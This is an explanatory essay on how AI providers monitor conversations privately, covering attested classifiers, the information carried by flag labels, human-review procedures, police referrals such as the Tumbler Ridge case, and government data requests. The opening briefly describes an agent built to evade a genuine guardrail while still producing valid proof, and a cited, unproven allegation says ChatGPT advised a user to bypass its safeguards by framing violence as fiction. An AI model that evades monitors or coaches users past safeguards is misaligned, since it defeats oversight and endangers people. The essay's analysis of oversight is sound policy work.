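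The proof shows that the check ran, but not that it worked. A dishonest developer could run the genuine guardrail but design the agent to evade it, so that harmful responses come with a valid proof. A provider could also prove that its misuse monitor had read a customer's conversations without proving that the monitor could detect an attack.

A hash also identifies a program, but somebody still has to read the source code to learn what the program does. Providers have a good reason to keep classifiers secret, because attackers would practise evading a published one. A provider could publish only the outer program that limits what leaves the environment. Outsiders could then confirm that each report was short, but they would still have to trust the provider about what the labels meant.

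The text also needs protection on its way to the monitor. WhatsApp encrypts a message on the phone so that only one particular environment can decrypt it, but an ordinary API request may be readable on several machines, including a network contractor's, before it reaches the model. Attesting the monitor at the end of that route doesn't prove that nobody copied the text earlier.

The hardware can also fail. In 2025 academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that used a device costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD environments. Someone who steals the signing keys can forge attestations. The attack requires physical access to the server, which the company running the data centre has. So the hardware makes cheating harder and probably easier to notice, but users still have to place some trust in that company.

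### How much a six-bit warning can reveal

Both companies emphasise how little information leaves the monitoring system. Suppose a provider has 21 categories of misuse, each with three levels of severity. That makes 63 labels, plus "no flag", or 64 possible reports. The most information one report can carry is

$$\log_2 64 = 6 \text{ bits}$$

Computers usually store a single letter in eight bits, so the whole report takes less space than one letter of the prompt.

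On average a report reveals even less. If software flags one exchange in a thousand, and uses the 63 labels equally often, the average information per report is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i \approx 0.017 \text{ bits}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of each possible report. Nearly all reports are "no flag", which the provider could have guessed. For most users, this is a strong argument that people at the provider learn almost nothing from the monitoring.

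However, the calculation doesn't restrict what the labels mean. Whoever chooses the classifier decides which facts the six bits disclose. A label could mean "is planning a cyberattack", but it could just as easily mean "is trying to organise a trade union" or "is looking for a divorce lawyer".

Providers have commercial reasons not to add such labels, and nothing suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic has done so. A government could still demand one. Critics of Apple's abandoned photo-scanning plan feared that governments would press Apple to add pictures to its list. A classifier may be easier to misuse than a list of pictures, because if the classifier is a language model, somebody can change what it looks for by editing a sentence in its instructions. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed its criteria for calling something unsafe or a cyberattack.

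Reports also accumulate. An account with 20 exchanges a day produces 7,300 a year, which together could carry up to 43,800 bits, about as much as 900 words of plain text. The real total would be far lower because almost every report is "no flag". But a provider that sees flags for debt, gambling and fraud on one account within a month learns more than any one flag would reveal.

Storing the text also lets the provider accumulate more information. Under the older zero retention, software could examine an exchange only once before the text was deleted. If the text stays available for 30 days, the provider can run a new classifier on the same conversations every day and receive up to six more bits each time. Answers to 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one possibility from about a million. A system that keeps the text and sends many tiny reports could therefore disclose more than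 one that sends a single larger report and deletes the text.

Providers could limit this by publishing the list of labels, announcing every change to it, and capping how often software may re-examine a conversation. Customers could also keep a copy of everything the software sends out. Private Safety Processing partly does this, because the customer's alert contains more than the one OpenAI receives. But a customer can only check the list of disclosures if it includes the "no flag" reports and no other channel exists, which again depends on someone verifying the software.

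### When the customer is the wrongdoer

Anthropic's system sends its warnings to the customer. If the customer is running the fraud, it learns from the warning what the software noticed and can change its methods. A dishonest customer could also disable its encryption key to stop the software from reading the history.

This is a minor risk for most of the businesses that helped design the system. A bank's most likely problems are a stolen key, a dishonest employee or an agent that exceeds its authority, and the bank wants to know about any of these. Checks on individual requests also continue, and a provider can suspend an account whose history it can no longer read. The risk grows as providers offer the arrangement to smaller and less familiar companies, or to companies that resell access to many users.

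OpenAI's design handles this case better, because OpenAI receives the category and severity and can act without the customer's cooperation. But it would be acting on little information. Serious misuse is rare, so most warnings may be false even if the classifier is accurate, and OpenAI's staff can't read the conversation to check.

### Appeals without the text

If OpenAI suspends a security firm's account for suspected hacking, the firm can search its own copy of the conversations and send OpenAI the part that shows the work was authorised. Under the older arrangement, it could do this only if it had kept its own log. The new systems therefore make mistaken suspensions easier to correct.

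A law firm may not be allowed to send the text to anyone, and would then have to choose between accepting a mistaken suspension and breaking its duty to a client. An independent reviewer with the right clearance could help, or the provider could run a different classifier on the same text inside the customer's environment. Either option would be less convincing than reading the conversation but better than arguing about the first classifier's label.

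Anthropic avoids some of these errors by letting the customer's own staff dismiss false warnings. That requires a security team with time to read the warnings. Wells Fargo has one, but a clinic with 12 employees probably doesn't. Gogia says zero retention moves the burden of keeping evidence to the customer.

Employees are in a weaker position than either company because their prompts are now stored in the employer's cloud and the employer receives the flags. Someone who asks a work chatbot about depression may be well protected from the provider's staff but hardly protected from their own manager.

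### Consumers are not covered

OpenAI's system doesn't cover Free, Plus, Go or Pro accounts, according to Axios, and Anthropic's is also for businesses. Anthropic was already storing consumers' conversations before June, so the 30-day rule changed nothing for them. Consumers therefore have less protection than businesses, though they are the people most likely to tell a chatbot about a divorce or an illness.

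There are practical reasons for this. A consumer usually has no cloud account to store the text in and no security team to receive a warning. Providers also know less about someone who signed up with an email address than about a bank they have a contract with. If a consumer is planning violence, a warning sent only to them would be useless, so the provider would have to receive it.

None of these reasons rules out a consumer version. A phone can hold an encryption key, and WhatsApp shows that trusted hardware can work for ordinary users at scale. The provider could receive a category and severity, as OpenAI does from businesses. It would then have to decide how to respond to a warning of violence without being able to read the message, and with no business customer to investigate.

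### Closed to people, open to machines

All these arrangements seal a conversation in only one of the three possible senses. They close it to the provider's staff, but software still reads everything. Anthropic's log of access to customers' data records when an employee views a conversation but not when a classifier does. Anthropic warns that an empty log "does not mean your content was not processed by automated systems".

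One reply is that having a second program scan the prompt adds little intrusion, since the model has to read it anyway. Much of the harm people fear from having a private message read comes from another person knowing what it says. If the software finds nothing and reports nothing, no one learns the contents through the scan, so no one can repeat them or hold them against the writer as a result.

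But the monitor reads the prompt to assess whether the user is dangerous, which is a different purpose from answering the user's question. People who know this may avoid asking about explosives for a novel, or about a drug overdose after a friend's death, even if no employee will see the question. EU legislators similarly described scanning messaging services for child abuse material as an interference with the rights of all users.

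Whether people can read the logs also depends on the customer's settings. Storage in the customer's cloud, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options in Anthropic's system, and a customer has to choose each one. If a company moves its logs to its own cloud but leaves Anthropic's human review switched on, Anthropic's reviewers can still read the logs.

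## When a warning justifies opening a conversation

If a warning contains only a category and a severity, the person reviewing it can't tell whether the user is planning a shooting or writing a thriller. In serious cases a person usually has to read some of the text, and for consumer accounts that person works for the provider. A provider that wants to keep conversations closed to people by default therefore needs a rule about when staff may open one, how much they may read, and who else finds out.

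### A staged procedure

The table sets out one possible procedure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each document some of its steps, but none appears to document all eight.

| Step | What the provider does | Do providers document it? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate stores | Keeps metadata and text in different systems, with different people in charge of each | Partly. Some businesses now hold the text themselves; separating the metadata as well is a proposal |
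| Warning | Flags an account or exchange automatically | Yes, all three, mostly with software that reads content |
| Written reason | Has the investigator record the suspected harm and why settling it requires the text | Proposal |
| Separate approval | Has someone outside the investigation accept, narrow or refuse the request | Partly. Microsoft requires a team manager's approval; Anthropic describes a controlled process |
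| Limited span | Opens only the messages named in the request | Proposal. OpenAI's reviewers also consider surrounding conversation and past behaviour |
| Permanent record | Logs who read what, in a form nobody can alter | Anthropic, for its most capable models |
| Notice | Tells the user afterwards that someone read the text | Mostly a proposal. Some of Anthropic's business customers can see a log of staff access |
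| Deletion | Deletes the opened copy after a fixed period | Partly. Anthropic may keep flagged text for two years |

Suppose software raises a warning about violence on one account. The investigator sees the category, the severity and the age of the account. She writes down what she suspects and asks for the flagged exchange and the 20 messages on either side. Her request goes to a colleague who isn't judged on how many cases the team closes. Once the colleague approves it, the system lets her read those messages for a day and logs the access. If they turn out to be a scene from a novel, the provider closes the case, deletes the copy and later tells the user what happened.

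An investigator has to give her reason before reading a conversation, because afterwards almost anyone can find a justification in what they read. The limit on how much of the conversation she can read is harder to defend, because the instruction "write this as fiction" may be 50 messages above the flagged one. She should therefore be able to ask to read more, with a new reason each time. In an emergency, she might read first and get approval within hours, as long as the log records this.

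In its April 2026 statement on violence, OpenAI says it limits reviewers' access and binds them to confidentiality, but does not mention a separate approver or an access log.

### Conditions from interception law

In *Klass v. Germany* (1978), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that state surveillance may stay secret while it lasts, but considered control by a judge desirable in principle. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), it condemned a system in which the security services could tap phones without showing the telephone company any authorisation. It also expected the authorities to tell people about the surveillance once doing so would no longer endanger its purpose, because someone who never learns of an interception can hardly challenge it.

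Most of the procedure follows from these rulings and the general conditions of necessity and proportionality. Necessity requires a written reason for opening a conversation, including why less intrusive evidence wouldn't be enough. For instance, a provider can often show from payment data that an account belongs to a reseller, so it would rarely need to open conversations for that purpose. Proportionality limits the span of conversations opened and reserves access for serious harms. The separate approver provides independent approval, the message to the user provides later notice, and a right of appeal backed by a reliable record provides a remedy.

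Necessity and proportionality carry over to companies fairly easily, at least in Europe, because the GDPR already requires something similar. Notice also carries over, since a provider can usually email the user. A European user seeking a remedy can complain to a data protection authority or go to court. OpenAI also lets users appeal against bans, but decides the appeals itself.

Independent approval is hard to reproduce inside an AI provider. A judge who approves a police search doesn't work for the police, but a provider's approver and investigator work for the same company, which may fear a lawsuit or bad publicity. A company also has no ordinary procedure for asking a court for permission to read its own records. An outside reviewer would help, though the provider would still choose and pay that person.

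The requirement of a precise law has only a weak equivalent for providers, because they write their own rules and can change them. OpenAI has at least published a threshold for going to the police, an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". According to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic had published no such threshold when it reported two Claude conversations to police within six weeks, one of them after a user allegedly threatened its chief executive.

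Interception law also normally requires approval before anyone collects a communication. An AI provider's software has already processed the prompt before a warning appears, so the approver can control only what people see.

A provider can close an account but can't imprison anyone, so for most misuse it can reasonably be held to lighter rules than a state. That reasoning no longer holds when the provider sends the conversation to the police, who then act on text that no judge allowed them to obtain.

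### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school and shot herself (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's head of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote that an automated system detected the school shooter's ChatGPT account, and staff then reviewed it to decide whether it broke the company's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not identify "credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for a referral. Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports the same events, also citing the company,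 which said it had found the user through efforts to detect "furtherance of violent activities".

The Wall Street Journal reported details of the decision that OpenAI has not officially confirmed. According to a summary by Israel National News, the user had described scenarios of gun violence over several days, which triggered automated alerts. Some employees urged the company to notify the Canadian authorities, but its leaders decided not to. About a dozen staff took part in the debate, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper that also cited the Journal.

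After the attack, OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, who confirmed this in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). Once the shooter's name was public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users who return had missed. O'Leary's letter doesn't give the date she opened it.

OpenAI had already loosened its referral criteria by the time of the letter. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to judge the risk imminent, and O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account if it were discovered today. The company also promised to give Canadian police a direct contact, improve its detection of returning users, and periodically check the thresholds its automated systems use. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not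 alerting the police. DW reported that British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

In October, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end chats in which someone fixates on violence. If it ends several, the company may pause the account, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026).

#### Allegations

Most published claims about what ChatGPT told the shooter are unproven. In September, an article in the American magazine Mother Jones said that ChatGPT had advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting violence as fiction. The article does not describe its sources, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). The journalist who wrote it was still seeking answers from OpenAI later that week, according to Vennavally-Rao (2026) in *Ottawa says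 Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*. Joveski (2026), in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, describes another media report, which alleges that the chatbot gave advice about 3D-printed weapon accessories.

Families of victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting have filed seven lawsuits in California, and school staff and students have brought another 30. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI has filed dozens of motions to dismiss suits by victims and families. Three days after that report, British Columbia announced its own suit, which accuses OpenAI of failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). OpenAI did not notify them before the attack, but it has not been established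 whether it had a legal duty to do so or whether a report would have prevented the shooting.

#### Whether metadata could have raised the warning

Metadata alone would probably not have raised the warning. If the Journal's account is right, the alerts came from what the user wrote about guns. One person talking to a chatbot over several days doesn't stand out by volume, timing or price. OpenAI hasn't published her account's metadata, which may show an unusual pattern, but even a striking one would hardly have suggested a school shooting.

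Metadata was more relevant to the second account. A shared device, phone number or network address might have linked it to the banned account. OpenAI presumably found it by searching for the shooter's name, which is ordinary account data.

#### The procedure applied to the case

The staged procedure's steps before opening the conversation would have made little difference. Several days of described gun violence is a good written reason to read it, and an approver would almost certainly have agreed. Staff had the text and disagreed about what it meant, so the decisive choice was whether to refer the case. That choice needs its own safeguard. For example, if any reviewer believes a threat is real, the provider could be required to consult an outside expert in violence before closing the case.

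A permanent record of who read what and why would have been useful after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating and has ordered OpenAI to produce documents. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). A company could still resist handing over such a record, but the record would have been made before anyone knew the outcome.

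The case is also a reason not to delete every opened conversation quickly. More than seven months passed between the ban and the attack. If OpenAI had deleted everything 30 days after closing the case, nobody could now check the decision against the text. When staff have considered a police referral, a provider could keep the file longer, closed to everyday use and with a fixed deletion date.

Notifying the user is also awkward in these cases. The provider can delay telling a potentially violent user that someone read their chats, but banning them reveals much of that anyway.

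### The case for reading more

Some rare and very serious harms are visible only in the text of a conversation, and a Florida case shows what a provider can catch by reading it. In March 2026, a 25-year-old financial analyst began telling ChatGPT about a breakup, and his messages soon turned into threats to rape and kill his former girlfriend, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which summarises reporting by USA Today. He wrote that he would kill her before the end of the month. OpenAI told the FBI, and in May federal agents gave the local sheriff two months of his messages. An officer who read them thought they showed rehearsal and planning rather than a vague outburst.

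The police also had evidence from outside the chats. The woman had saved screenshots of his harassing messages, many of them threatening, and he had kept contacting her from app-generated phone numbers. He pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking and written death threats, and received eight years' probation. Nobody can know whether he would have attacked her. According to *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), he had told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none. Still, OpenAI's report brought police to a woman who was already being stalked, and it's very hard to see how metadata could have led them to her.

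The argument for reading more conversations is that a user loses some privacy when a trained reviewer opens an innocent conversation and closes it again, but people may die if the reviewer never opens one that contains a genuine plan to harm people. On this view, a provider should accept many unnecessary readings to find one real threat.

Without a limit, though, this reasoning would justify having people read everything. It also works only if someone has time to read the extra flags. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. Sending such a team twice as many flags could delay the urgent ones. More reviewers, or better sorting before anyone opens a chat, would probably help more than a lower threshold by itself.

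### The case for reading less

The two-stage calculation showed that most warnings may concern innocent people. Human review removes many of these mistakes, but some will reach the police. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 and says they are helping to disrupt violent plots. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company didn't disclose how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. Without outcomes, outsiders can't estimate how often the referrals are wrong. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but hasn't committed to publishing those numbers.

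One case that OpenAI cites in support of its referrals illustrates the risk. Brazilian police arrested a 36-year-old farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. They held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching the boy. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that investigators received only his side of the conversation. He may be guilty, and a child's life may have been at stake, but OpenAI counted the case as a success before a court had decided it.

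The Florida file also contained only the user's messages. Leaving out the chatbot's responses protects little privacy and can change the meaning. If a chatbot playing a detective asks the user how the murderer got in, the user's answer looks like a confession when read without the question. The limited span that the provider opens or sends on should therefore include both the user's messages and the chatbot's responses.

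Futurism raised the possibility that a hoaxer could exploit referrals by impersonating someone and typing violent threats into ChatGPT, so that armed police raid the victim's home. Metadata could help a provider reduce this risk by showing whether the account's history fits the claimed identity. Many readers also objected that sending armed officers into a mental health crisis can make it worse.

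The other main objection is that people will stop asking for help if they expect their conversations to be read. EFF, an American digital rights group, makes this argument with examples such as a question about how to leave an abusive relationship, but gives no data. The best evidence comes from other services. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the Snowden revelations of June 2013. His study supports the idea that surveillance deters people, but it concerned state surveillance and reading Wikipedia, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be on people confiding in a chatbot.

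OpenAI tries to limit the harm. When users express suicidal intent, ChatGPT directs them to professional help instead of the company contacting the police, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. But few people in a crisis will have read the policy, and somebody who is both suicidal and furious with a relative may fall under both its rule for suicidal users and its rule for threats to others. If such people stop telling ChatGPT what they are thinking, the provider loses both the warning and the chance to calm them down, which would cancel some of the benefit of reading more conversations.

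Providers can sometimes involve someone other than the police without passing on the text. OpenAI, for example, can alert parents who have linked their account to a teenager's about acute distress, but it doesn't let them read the conversations. For a frightened or confused 15-year-old, this is probably a better first step than a police visit, unless the danger comes from a parent.

### How storage shapes what the state can obtain

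A provider's storage rules determine much of what the police can later obtain. If the provider never stored a conversation, the police can't get its text with a warrant. The provider may still have the account name, payment details and times of use, because it keeps them for billing and security.

The legal order a provider requires can also depend on whether authorities want content or metadata. Under OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), its American company gives US authorities content only in response to a warrant or equivalent. It gives them other user data in response to a subpoena, which generally doesn't require a judge to find probable cause. The Irish company, which serves users in the European Economic Area, requires a judicially authorised order from Irish authorities, and the policy makes no separate rule for metadata. In an emergency involving a risk of death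 or serious injury, either company may disclose data without any of these.

OpenAI says it tells users about a government demand before disclosing their data, unless notice would be illegal, dangerous or counterproductive. It can give delayed notice once a secrecy order expires. It promises less notice to users whose conversations its own staff read.

The table gives OpenAI's figures for the government requests it received. The later figures come from its *Trust & transparency* page, and the earlier ones from its *Report on Government Requests for User Data*.

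| Type of request | Received, July–December 2025 | Requests that led to disclosure | Accounts disclosed | Received, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content, such as names, email addresses and payments | 224 | 146 | 307 | 620 |
| Content, such as prompts, responses and files | 75 | 62 | 84 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 1 | 28 |

Within half a year, requests for content nearly doubled and requests for other data nearly tripled. Authorities now request metadata about four times as often as content. OpenAI's latest figures don't include disclosures, so they don't show how often authorities obtained data. The counts for late 2025 also exclude secret national security demands, which American law lets companies report only in broad ranges. OpenAI's range was 0 to 249.

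Anthropic received far fewer requests in late 2025. Two were for content, covering eight accounts, and 20 were for other data. It provided data in response to both content requests but only seven of the others.

OpenAI made more referrals in the third quarter of 2026 than it received content requests in the previous six months. The comparison is rough, because a request can cover several accounts and OpenAI hasn't said how much text accompanies a referral. But OpenAI may now send conversations to the police more often by its own decision than under a warrant. That strengthens the case for a separate approver, since no judge reviews a referral before it reaches the police.

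Deletion protects only conversations that have already been deleted when a demand arrives. OpenAI will preserve existing data for 90 days at the request of American authorities, and can extend this by another 90. Courts can also order a provider to stop deleting future data. Malkin (2026) recounts in *When Conversations with AI Become Evidence* that the court in the copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to keep output logs "that would otherwise be deleted". A provider that stores every conversation and promises to delete it in 30 days is therefore more exposed to such demands than one that never stores it.

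A provider's system design can also limit what authorities can get through demands that don't name a suspect. According to EFF, Google spent years answering warrants for everyone near a given place, then changed its systems so that it could hardly supply such location data in bulk. OpenAI's policy requires a request to identify the accounts unambiguously, which would seem to rule out the reverse-prompt warrants that Christakis expects. A court might disagree with that policy, but it can't order a provider to search text the provider hasn't kept.

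Data derived from conversations could weaken this protection. OpenAI describes content as the text or files input to or output from its services, and its examples of non-content don't include titles, topic labels or classifier scores. If a provider treated these as non-content, the police could learn, without a warrant for the conversation, that software had flagged an account for planned violence. The written reason in the staged procedure creates the same problem, because it may well summarise what the user said. A provider should give such records the same protection as the text they describe, and keep the written reasons short.
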